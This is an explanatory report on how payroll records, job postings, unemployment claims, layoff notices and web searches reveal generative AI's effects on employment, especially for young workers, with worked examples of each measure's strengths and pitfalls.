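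In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, hires of young workers dropped right after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, young workers' employment there fell by 12 percent after statistical adjustment, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Their employment remained stable in less exposed industries. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but Tucker finds the same link between exposure and lower hiring in most of the economy. Young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the exposed industries.

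The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the recovery reflects a smaller workforce. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 100 a year, a rate of 10 percent. If its young workforce shrinks by 12 percent to 880, hiring 88 a year brings the rate back to 10 percent. The industry is then hiring 12 fewer young people a year than before, and the lost jobs have not returned.

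These results make it unlikely that the ADP pattern comes only from ADP's particular mix of clients. They do not confirm its size, because Tucker's data assigns exposure by industry rather than occupation. It counts a young security guard at a bank as exposed but may leave out a young programmer at a supermarket chain.

The timing has more than one possible explanation. When ChatGPT appeared, young workers' job gains and the hiring of young workers to replace departing staff both fell abruptly compared with those of older workers in the same industries. But few employers could have handed much work to ChatGPT within weeks, so the sudden drop suggests they either cut hiring in anticipation or responded to something else. Tucker also finds that some trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment.

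Tucker's paper, published in April 2026, uses data up to mid-2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had published payroll data up to July 2025 within about a month of that date. Payroll records therefore showed the pattern roughly eight months before official records supported it, though with a less certain estimate of its size.

### Permanent contracts in France

A French study combines official hiring records with the occupation detail that Tucker lacks. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined the starts and ends of permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in more than 1,500 occupations, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Translators, journalists and business analysts were among the most exposed.

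Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). This 20.8-point gap is smaller for older workers, as in the American data. Hires of young workers in the most exposed occupations were about 22 percent lower than if they had kept pace with those in the least exposed (1 − 0.717/0.925). The 19 percent gap in ADP's records is in the number of people employed, not in hires.

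Employment can fall much less than hiring when fewer people leave their jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) reports that permanent contracts ended 23 percent less often among young people in the most exposed occupations, and 6 percent less often in the least exposed. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 hires and 1,000 departures a year. If hires fall by 28 percent and departures by 23 percent, it has 720 hires and 770 departures, so it loses 50 jobs a year instead of the 280 it would lose if departures stayed the same.

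The same article reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed occupations. This figure is not a count of lost jobs. Each move between firms adds a departure and a hire, so both numbers fall when workers change employers less often, even if nobody loses work. The slowdown in moves still hurts people looking for a first permanent job, because fewer posts become vacant.

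The researchers also linked the contract records to a Banque de France survey of firms' AI use. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. This suggests that heavy users have not cut staff overall, though they may have changed whom they hire. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, and some may already be hiring less in anticipation.

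## Do job postings show the change sooner?

An employer that wants fewer staff can stop advertising months before its payroll shrinks, so job postings should show a fall in hiring before payroll records do. Postings also describe the tasks the employer wants done, which payroll records do not. Postings have fallen further in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but studies of the same advertisements disagree about whether AI is the reason. The clearest early effect of generative AI appeared in online freelance work, where clients buy one task at a time.

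### From advertisements to an index

Indeed runs a job site, while Lightcast and Revelio Labs sell labour market data. All three collect job postings from across the web, remove duplicates and sort the rest by occupation. The table below compares their methods, as described by Indeed Hiring Lab, Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* and Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025).

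| | Indeed | Lightcast | Revelio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Employers who post directly, company websites, recruitment software | More than 220,000 job boards and company websites, past and present | Company websites, job boards, staffing firms |
| Test for a duplicate | Same job on several sites | Same title, employer and location within 60 days | Same role, employer and city, overlapping dates, and more than 80% similarity in the wording of these details |
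| Occupation | Indeed's own categories, based on job titles | Written rules, then a machine learning model if no rule fits | A model that matches the text to O\*NET occupations |
| Seasonal adjustment | Daily | Data not smoothed | Monthly |

Lightcast discards up to 80 percent of the advertisements it collects because it classes them as duplicates. After 60 days it treats a repeated advertisement as new, so a job that a firm advertises somewhere every day for a year counts six times. Before it adopted AI, the invented customer service company hired 36 agents a year, but that hiring would appear as only six postings a year if the company kept renewing one advertisement.

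Indeed publishes daily values of its job postings index every week, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Postings Tracker*. Indeed removes the usual seasonal pattern, averages the last seven days and sets the level on 1 February 2020 to 100. It bases the current year's seasonal pattern on the previous three years, so if shops advertise holiday jobs two weeks earlier than usual, the index rises and then falls even if they hire the same number of people.

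Indeed Hiring Lab's *The Big Picture* (2026) put the index at 101.0 in June 2026, so employers were advertising about as many jobs as before the pandemic. Berger (2026) noted in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that postings had stopped falling year on year after almost four years. AI has not caused a general collapse in job postings, though it could still have reduced them in particular occupations.

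### Why advertising should fall before employment

As in the invented customer service team, employment falls only gradually after a cut in hiring. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 jobs, 3 percent of the workers leave each month and employers replace them all. Employers then cut hiring by 20 percent and keep it there. After *t* months, employment has fallen by

20% × (1 − 0.97ᵗ)

If hiring falls by 20 percent, employment could be down by 0.6 percent after one month, about 6 percent after a year and about 10 percent after two. Postings would fall by the full 20 percent at once if advertising falls in line with hiring. So an 18 percent fall in postings does not mean that 18 percent of the jobs have gone.

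### How closely postings follow openings and hires

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, compared Indeed's index with the official job openings survey. EPI's *Historically, Indeed job posting closely relate to total job openings* gives the relation, with openings in thousands:

official openings = 65 × Indeed index − 251

At an index value of 100, the formula predicts about 6.2 million openings. It explains 91 percent of the variation in openings from October 2020 to August 2025, but most of that variation comes from one large swing, when openings rose from 6.8 million to 12.1 million and then fell to 7.2 million.

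The smaller movements match poorly. In EPI's monthly figures, the formula predicted too many openings in every month from May 2023 to July 2024, by about 560,000 on average, and too few in every month from October 2024 to August 2025, by about 420,000. In five of the first eight months of 2025, the predicted and official figures moved in opposite directions. Some of these differences may come from the official survey, since only about 35 percent of employers now respond to it, according to Revelio Labs. A drift that affects all postings equally does little to distort comparisons between occupations, but someone could mistake it for an effect of AI in the national total.

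Revelio's postings and official openings both fell by roughly 30 percent between January 2022 and mid-2025. Revelio counts many more openings than the official survey because it includes every advertisement that was live at any time in the month. The survey counts only jobs that are open on the last business day of the month and that the employer means to fill within 30 days.

Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) compares each occupation's share of postings with its share of new hires. The correlations range from 0.72 to 0.86 in the UK, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but are only 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain. They suggest that the jobs on Indeed resemble the jobs people get, but they don't test whether postings predict next quarter's hiring.

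Occupations are a weak point in Lightcast's data too, and research on AI depends mainly on them. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD paper, compared the data with official vacancy figures in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, and found that they matched considerably better by region than by occupation or industry.

### Two studies of Lightcast's postings

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank study by Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), uses 285 million US job postings that Lightcast collected from early 2018 to mid-2025. It compares two groups of occupations with similar exposure to AI, one where AI is more likely to replace workers and one where it is less likely to. The estimate is the change in the first group's postings after ChatGPT's release minus the change in the second group's.

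Postings in the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the others. The gap grew from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent by the third. It was 20 percent for jobs that did not require extensive experience and 40 percent in administrative support.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) also uses Lightcast's postings but finds little sign of an AI effect. It compares quarterly postings for occupations that score at least 0.2 on Anthropic's observed exposure measure with postings for the rest. Postings for the exposed occupations fell behind, but the gap began to open before 2022, did not clearly widen faster after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. If AI were gradually taking over these jobs, the gap should have kept widening.

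Both studies use Lightcast's data, so their disagreement must come mainly from how they group occupations and estimate the gap. A trend that began before ChatGPT's release can produce a large before-and-after difference. If postings for exposed occupations had been falling by 2 percent a quarter since early 2022, their average after the release would be well below their earlier average, even if the release changed nothing.

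The studies also disagree about junior jobs. The New York Fed finds that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. Simon (2025), cited in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), found that 10 extra points of exposure went with an 11 percent fall in entry-level demand and a 7 percent rise in senior roles.

Lightcast's seniority labels may hide part of any difference. Lightcast marks a posting as junior or senior only when the title or text makes the level clear. In the Lightcast sample used in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), 87 percent of postings had neither label. These unlabelled postings probably include many ordinary entry-level jobs, and a comparison of labelled postings would miss a decline in them.

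The public did not learn of the change sooner from job postings than from payroll records. The World Bank study of postings appeared in November 2025, three months after Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first payroll results, and its data ended a month earlier than theirs.

### Firms that adopt AI

Occupation scores do not show which employers use AI. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, combined Lightcast's postings with the Census Bureau's business survey and found no fall in postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. They looked only at total postings, so they could have missed firms replacing junior postings with senior ones.

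Hosseini and Lichtinger find evidence of such a shift, using Revelio's job postings and online résumés for about 65 million US workers. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least once for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,000 firms (3.7 percent) had done so, and these firms accounted for about 16 percent of employment.

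Hosseini and Lichtinger then calculated, in effect,

(junior growth − senior growth at adopters) − (junior growth − senior growth at other firms)

If junior employment falls by 4 percent and senior employment rises by 4 percent at firms that adopt AI, junior growth minus senior growth is −8 percentage points at those firms. If both rise by 1 percent at other firms, the same gap there is 0, so the difference between the two groups of firms is −8 points. A shock that affects junior and senior employment at a firm equally cancels out of this calculation.

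Their actual estimate was close to zero from 2018 to the end of 2022, apart from a brief dip in early 2021, and then fell to about −9 percent within six quarters. Adopters' hiring of juniors slowed sharply, and junior departures also fell. When the researchers aligned firms by the date each first advertised for an integrator, junior employment was 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand.

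As in Tucker's data, the fall began too early for automation alone to explain it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI, but can't test this directly. If those firms overestimated AI, the fall could reverse. The method also can't separate AI's effect from anything else that affected only juniors at adopting firms at the same time, such as a decision to move junior work abroad, which would make the estimated effect too large. Errors in identifying adopters probably make it too small, because a firm whose staff use AI without an integrator counts as a non-adopter.

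Even a correct estimate would not show how many junior jobs the country has lost, because juniors turned away by companies using AI may find work elsewhere. Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026) reports that companies using AI are adding staff faster than others, while demand for occupations highly exposed to AI is falling, especially for juniors.

### How the content of jobs is changing

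Job advertisements may show changes in tasks that payroll records don't, such as a junior accountant going from entering invoices to checking invoices that AI has entered. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms to O\*NET tasks. After 2023, tasks exposed to AI became less likely to appear in junior advertisements from firms that had adopted AI, but not in those firms' senior advertisements. Tasks typical of senior staff did not start appearing in the junior ones.

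To measure the change across the whole US economy, Wang and colleagues sampled 9.4 million job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model listed three to ten tasks in each posting, and another rated every task on a scale based on Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. The same model rated old and new postings, so a lower score means that the advertised tasks changed, not that AI became less capable.

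Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because the jobs they advertise contain fewer exposed tasks. Suppose half of all postings are for support agents, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for electricians, with 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, agents make up 40 percent of postings and their exposure is 0.7, so the average is 0.4. The fall of 0.1 has three parts:

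- The shift in postings, at the old exposure: −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.06
- The change in agents' tasks, at the old share of postings: 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05
- The overlap between the two: −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01

Wang and colleagues made this calculation for thousands of groups of postings that shared an occupation, industry and seniority level. The table shows how much each part contributed from the third quarter of 2023 onward, ignoring plus and minus signs.

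| | Shift between jobs | Change within jobs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All postings | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

A study that counts only the number of job postings in each occupation would miss the 39 percent. But the total change is small. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 after it, and some of that fall comes from a decline in remote postings, which tend to be more exposed.

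A change within a group also doesn't prove that anyone rewrote a job. If banks that give junior accountants work highly exposed to AI stop advertising while other banks continue, the group's average exposure falls even though the remaining jobs haven't changed. Following the same employers over time would help distinguish rewritten jobs from a change in which employers are advertising.

Revelio Labs now publishes a monthly tracker that also covers job content, based on job advertisements and on what workers report doing. It estimates the share of work activities that would have to change to restore the mix of a year earlier. That share was historically about 4 percent but had reached 8 percent by mid-2026, and 94 percent of the change was within occupations. Wang and colleagues' within-occupation figure is much lower, at 39 percent, but it covers only changes in exposure to AI, not all changes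 in activities. Outside the United States, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that Chinese postings have shifted towards creativity and problem-solving and away from documentation and design.

### Freelance work reacted first

Demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI can easily replace fell by 20 to 50 percent on online freelance platforms, according to a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Demand for AI-related work grew. The first studies to find falling demand or earnings date from 2023, when researchers had only a few months of data from after ChatGPT's release.

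Short contracts explain much of the speed. In the earlier example, where 3 percent of employees leave each month, employment takes more than six years to make 90 percent of its adjustment to lower hiring. If half of all contracts end each month, the same adjustment takes just over three months. A client can stop buying translations without dismissing anyone. Freelancers also often sell a single task, while an employee whose translations go to AI may still have meetings to run and customers to call.

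Freelance platforms can give early warning about particular tasks, but a 30 percent fall in freelance translation does not imply a similar fall in translators' employment. Payroll records do not cover self-employed freelancers, and Lightcast removes some gig-work advertisements as spam. Someone using only those sources could have missed AI's earliest visible effect, which was on freelance work.

### When postings and hiring diverge

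Most of the errors in postings data affect one part of a simple identity:

postings = hires × advertisements per hire

An employer may use one advertisement to fill ten posts, or fill a post without advertising. If that habit stays constant, the index still shows the correct percentage change in hiring. The problem arises when advertisements per hire change, and researchers can correct for some of the causes:

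- When one advertisement covers several posts, Lightcast records the number if the employer states it.
- An employer may leave an advertisement up after filling the job. Indeed publishes a separate index of postings no more than seven days old, which reduces the problem.
- If firms move from one job board to another, collecting from many sites and following the same employers' own websites limits the error. Neither helps if firms switch to referrals.
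- Data companies also change their methods. Indeed revised its history in November 2024, and Lightcast reclassifies all its past postings every month. This keeps old and new data comparable, but published results can change, so researchers need to save the version they used.

AI has added a harder problem by making advertisements easier to write, which Wiles and Horton (2025) study. Suppose AI leads employers to hire 10 percent fewer people, but easier drafting raises the number of advertisements per hire by 15 percent. Postings then rise by 3.5 percent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035), even though hiring has fallen. Removing duplicates does not help, because the extra advertisements may be for jobs that employers are not fully committed to filling.

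AI drafting can also change the wording of an advertisement when the job hasn't changed. If a chatbot adds "prepare weekly reports" to every office advertisement, measured exposure rises even if nobody prepares more reports. Even without AI drafting, advertisements contain only what employers choose to include and don't show firms retraining existing staff, as Magrini (2025) points out in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*.

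Comparing each firm's job postings with its later hires would show whether the number of postings per hire had changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data make this possible because they include both postings and résumés from the same firms. But workers often update their online profiles late, especially after a layoff. Hosseini and Lichtinger first downloaded their résumé data in May 2025, then again in April 2026 to capture late updates. Waiting for résumés to be updated removes much of the speed advantage of using postings.

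## Do unemployment claims and layoff notices show AI job losses?

Laid-off workers can file for unemployment within days, and employers often give a public reason for layoffs. California was the first state to track unemployment claims by AI exposure. Layoffs there have not risen overall in jobs exposed to AI, though claims have increased among college graduates and technology workers in those jobs. Employers give conflicting explanations for layoffs. They blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in 2026, but no company reported automation in the first year that New York asked about it on an official form.

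### From a claim form to an exposure group

Californians who lose a job through no fault of their own, and who earned enough beforehand, can claim up to half their previous pay for 26 weeks, with a limit of $450 a week. They choose their last occupation from a list. In June 2026 the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, and the state's Employment Development Department used this information to launch the California AI-Unemployment Tracker. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, describe the method:

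1. They count each month's initial claims, which include new claims and old ones that people reopen after a spell of work.
2. They give each claimant's occupation two scores. Potential exposure is Eloundou and colleagues' β. Observed exposure is the occupation's share of Claude conversations in the first Anthropic Economic Index.
3. They class the top quarter of scores as high exposure, the middle half as moderate and the bottom quarter as low.
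4. They average the claims over three months to reduce noise. Recent updates also adjust for the usual seasonal pattern.

The occupation codes are so coarse that one code covers both bookkeepers, with a β of 0.80, and stock clerks, with 0.18. In a worked example, Hyman and colleagues give this code the employment-weighted average of its occupations' scores, which is 0.53 and above the 0.49 threshold for high exposure. Stock clerks make up about a fifth of the workers in that average, so a wave of warehouse layoffs could look like a rise in claims from AI-exposed workers.

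The two scores also differ considerably, with a correlation of 0.55 across occupations. Proofreaders have a β of 0.975, but their tasks account for only 0.04 percent of Claude use.

The tracker's main strength is speed. According to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the October figures were due on 12 November, while the payroll-based Canaries Dashboard launched with data about two months old.

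### No statewide surge, but more claims from some groups

The June 2026 report covers claims up to May. After ChatGPT's release, claims from occupations with high, moderate and low AI exposure moved roughly in parallel. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. Using Massenkoff and McCrory's newer measure of observed exposure did not change the overall result.

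Hyman and colleagues did find increases in three groups:

- **College graduates:** among people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations, claims rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in the least exposed jobs rose less.
- **The San Francisco Bay Area:** claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed high compared with the rest of the state.
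- **Technology sectors:** claims from highly exposed occupations jumped in 2023 in professional services and in the information sector. UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) reports that claims in the information sector have since returned to their earlier level.

The statewide total can stay flat despite these increases. The extra 3,000 monthly claims from graduates are about 6 percent of all claims from highly exposed occupations, and ordinary fluctuations in claims from other workers could hide an increase that small.

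It is less clear that AI caused these job losses. Claims peaked in mid-2023, when technology firms were cutting staff after hiring heavily in the pandemic. In the Bay Area, claimants' average exposure to AI began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues accept that the first increase probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, but they find it harder to explain without AI why claims were still high in 2026. High interest rates or a long slump in the technology sector could also have kept claims high.

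They also conclude that layoffs, as well as slower hiring, have reduced employment in some exposed jobs. The fall in departures at ADP's clients is compatible with this, because departures include quits as well as layoffs.

Hyman and colleagues tested whether the tracker can detect AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Claims from these firms had been steady at about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among workers in highly exposed occupations. About 58 percent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. This shows that claims respond quickly to mass layoffs, but the test relies on the employers' word that AI was the reason. A software company that cut the same jobs because of falling sales would produce the same jump in claims.

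### September 2026, when claims rose and the average fell

In September 2026, seasonally adjusted unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI rose modestly from the month before. The same update showed that the three-month average, which was not seasonally adjusted, fell by 4.4 percent on the measure of potential exposure and 9.1 percent on the measure of observed exposure.

The averages also compare different months. The August average covers June, July and August, and the September average replaces June with September, so

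change in the average = (September claims − June claims) / 3

On the potential measure, the average fell by 2,300, so there were about 6,900 fewer claims in September than in June. On the observed measure, there were about 19,500 fewer. Claims usually peak in summer, so much of this drop was probably seasonal, and claims could still have risen slightly between August and September.

The October update, the latest available, uses seasonally adjusted averages. On the potential measure, the average fell by 1.3 percent, from 50,500 claims in September to 49,800. On the observed measure, it fell by 2.0 percent to 64,500. The 49,900 published for September on the potential measure was not seasonally adjusted, so comparing it with October's figure would hide most of the fall.

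California Policy Lab described every monthly change from July to October as within the range of recent fluctuations. A fairly large AI layoff would not stand out from those fluctuations. If a company dismissed 1,000 workers in jobs highly exposed to AI and 58 percent of them filed for unemployment in the same month, the three-month average would rise by fewer than 200 claims. The smallest change in any of the four monthly updates was about 500 claims.

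### People who never file a claim

The tracker shows no disproportionate rise in claims from young workers in exposed jobs. This is consistent with the payroll studies, which attribute the gap for young workers mainly to reduced hiring. New graduates who aren't hired usually can't claim unemployment benefits. The tracker's chart also leaves out people aged 16 to 25 because they file so few claims that the figures are very noisy.

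Other people lose work without appearing in the claims data:

- Self-employed people, including the online freelancers who were among the first to lose work to generative AI, do not qualify.
- Some workers are ineligible because of their immigration status.
- Some do not know about the benefits, find a new job quickly or stop looking for work.

Workers whose employer moves them to other tasks don't file either.

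### What employers told New York

Layoff notices can arrive earlier than unemployment claims. Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). New York requires 90 days' notice, and its rules apply to employers with at least 50 employees that lay off 25 or more. A notice there can come three months before the first claim.

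In March 2025, New York began asking employers that file layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must name the technology. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none answered yes.

Chance probably doesn't explain why none of the 160 New York companies said yes. Employers nationwide blamed AI for about 5 percent of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025. If each company independently had a 5 percent chance of saying yes, the probability that none would is 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. The comparison is rough, because a few very large companies could account for most of the cuts blamed on AI. Still, New York's result suggests that some employers did not report automation, or did not think the question applied to them.

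When New York's governor proposed asking employers about AI in layoff notices, there was no guidance on how they should present the information, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. A company that reorganised around AI a year before it cut staff may not know whether automation "contributed" to the cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed by Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

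Connecticut has asked a similar question since October 2026, and California will do so from July 2027. But according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), the California law leaves the size thresholds unchanged, so small layoffs still won't require notice. A decision to stop hiring won't require notice either.

### The monthly count of cuts blamed on AI

The best-known figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. In the table, the November 2026 totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The July totals come from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), and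 the August to October row is the difference.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 54,694 announced job cuts, or 5 percent of the total. The number has since grown 2.6-fold, while the share has more than quadrupled. The share grew faster because total announced cuts fell by 41 percent. They fell partly because 2025 had included a wave of federal government layoffs.

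Even if AI caused all 142,393 cuts, they would average about 13,000 a month, or about a quarter of 1 percent of all departures from US jobs.

The monthly figures are too erratic to track displacement. Cuts blamed on AI rose 17-fold, from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. AI use could not plausibly have changed enough to explain that, and the increase probably came from a few large announcements. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Employers in Ohio, where the company is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier.

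Procter & Gamble's plan also shows that the date of an announcement is a poor guide to when jobs disappear. Challenger's count includes cuts that may be years away, and some may never happen. When a company gives several reasons for a cut, the AI total depends on how Challenger classifies it. Its published categories appear not to overlap, so each cut would go under a single reason, even if AI played only a small part.

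### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Employers may overstate AI's role in layoffs because investors are likely to prefer a company that says new technology lets it employ fewer people to one that admits to weak sales or to hiring too many people in the pandemic. SIEPR reports that industry leaders and economists are sceptical of employers' claims that AI caused layoffs, and cites an article in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accuses technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. Altman has his own reason to say so, since his company sells AI and might prefer that people blame something else for lost jobs.

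A company can also truthfully cite AI as a reason for layoffs when AI has taken over none of its work. According to SIEPR, some companies appear to be cutting staff to free up money for AI investments. The remaining employees may still be doing the same tasks, so counting these layoffs as displacement would overstate how much work AI has taken over.

Employers also have reasons to understate AI's role. Saying that AI has replaced workers can harm a company's reputation, as WIRED noted in an article summarised in Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. It could also create legal obligations. SHRM reports that New York's original proposal would have required employers that laid people off because of AI to give them access to training programmes. A company might therefore mention AI in a presentation to investors but not on a government form.

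Surveys weaken both incentives because they publish totals instead of named companies' answers. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey described by SIEPR, 80 percent of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. Nearly all firms in the Census Bureau's survey also reported no effect on employment.

These answers and Challenger's total can both be accurate. A few hundred large companies could account for all 142,393 cuts, and they would barely affect the results of a survey that counts each of the country's millions of employers equally.

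## Do web searches and online discussion give earlier warning?

The Department of Labor publishes unemployment claims each Thursday for the week ending the previous Saturday. Many people who have just lost a job look up how to claim, or write online about losing it, days before those figures appear. Adding these searches and posts has considerably improved forecasts of claims in sharp downturns, but searches have added little in calmer times. Learning about AI's effect on work from searches and posts is much harder.

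### From searches to a forecast

Google Trends, a free service, publishes an index of how often people search for a word or topic. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the matching ones by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (share of searches this week) / (highest weekly share in the period)

If "file for unemployment" makes up 2 of every 100,000 searches this week and made up 5 of every 100,000 in its busiest week, this week's index is 40. The index does not show how many people searched for the phrase, and it falls if people search for other things more often.

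Google Trends draws a new sample of searches every day, so the same request can return slightly different figures on different days. It also shows rare searches as zero to protect privacy. The index is therefore least reliable for small places and unusual phrases. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that the number of zeros in their data rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024, possibly because Google had changed its algorithm.

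Choi and Varian (2011), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, show how searches enter a forecast. Both worked at Google. They began with a model that uses only past claims:

log(claims this week) = *a* + *b* × log(claims last week)

They then added two search indices, one for jobs and one for welfare and unemployment:

log(claims this week) = *a* + *b* × log(claims last week) + *c* × job searches + *d* × welfare searches

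In the first equation, *b* was 0.98, so the forecast was close to last week's figure. In the second, a rise of 10 points in both indices raised the forecast by about 1 percent. Choi and Varian tested whether searches improved the forecasts by applying each equation to weeks they had not used to estimate it and comparing the average errors.

### Most useful when claims change suddenly

Varian and Choi (2009), in *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits*, reported that adding search data cut the average error in predicting claims by 15.7 percent. Results two years later were more mixed. Adding search data raised the average error from 3.37 to 3.68 percent over the whole test period, but lowered it from 3.98 to 3.44 percent, a 13.6 percent improvement, during the recession of December 2007 to June 2009.

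In a calm week, last week's claims predict this week's well, and searches add mainly noise. Searches help when claims change direction, but a forecaster has to choose a model before knowing whether they will. The results also depend on what is being forecast. *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment* found that an index of job searches improved forecasts of the monthly unemployment rate before, during and after that recession.

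The pandemic was a much harder test. In the week ending 21 March 2020, claims rose from about 250,000 to 2.9 million. The table compares a search-based forecast from Williams (2020), *Forecasting Initial Unemployment Claims using Google Searches*, with three forecasts from Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*

| Forecast for the week to 21 March 2020 | Claims |
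|---|---|
| Past claims and professional forecasters' consensus | 327,000 |
| Google searches (Williams) | More than 1.6 million |
| The consensus model plus Twitter posts containing set phrases | 2.32 million |
| The consensus model plus Twitter posts found by an AI model | 2.66 million |
| Actual | 2.9 million |

Searches gave a clear warning of a record, though the forecast based on them was far too low. The Twitter forecasts came closer. Lee and colleagues calculated the share of 31.5 million US users who had said in the past seven days that they were out of work, then reweighted the users by age, sex and state to resemble the population. A list of phrases such as "I just lost my job" found 29 percent of the relevant posts. Their AI model, which also recognised slang and misspellings, found 77 percent with no more false alarms.

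From 2020 to 2022, adding the AI-based index cut the typical error by 54 percent over the two weeks before each release. It still helped when the comparison model already included Google searches. But Twitter, now X, has heavily restricted access to its data since 2023, so researchers can't easily run the method today.

In a more recent evaluation, *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026) forecast the monthly unemployment rate from 13 series. Google searches about unemployment are among the four that most influence the model. The evaluation covers January 2018 to March 2026, except the last quarter of 2025, which they left out because of the government shutdown.

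| Forecast of the unemployment rate | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All 13 series | 0.14 |
| Without economists' consensus forecast | 0.18 |
| Also without claims and the official hiring and layoff rates | 0.27 |
| Economists' consensus forecast alone | 0.23 |
| No change from last month | 0.30 |

Without the official series, the model was less accurate than the economists, even though it still included searches, job postings and surveys. The full model was clearly more accurate than the economists only for just under two years around the pandemic. Brave and colleagues did not test the model with only searches removed, so the table doesn't show how much searches contributed.

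### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

A search index can also stop working without warning. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the official figures came out. According to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, Google compared 50 million common queries with past official data and kept the 45 that matched best. At first the estimates seemed to be 97 percent accurate.

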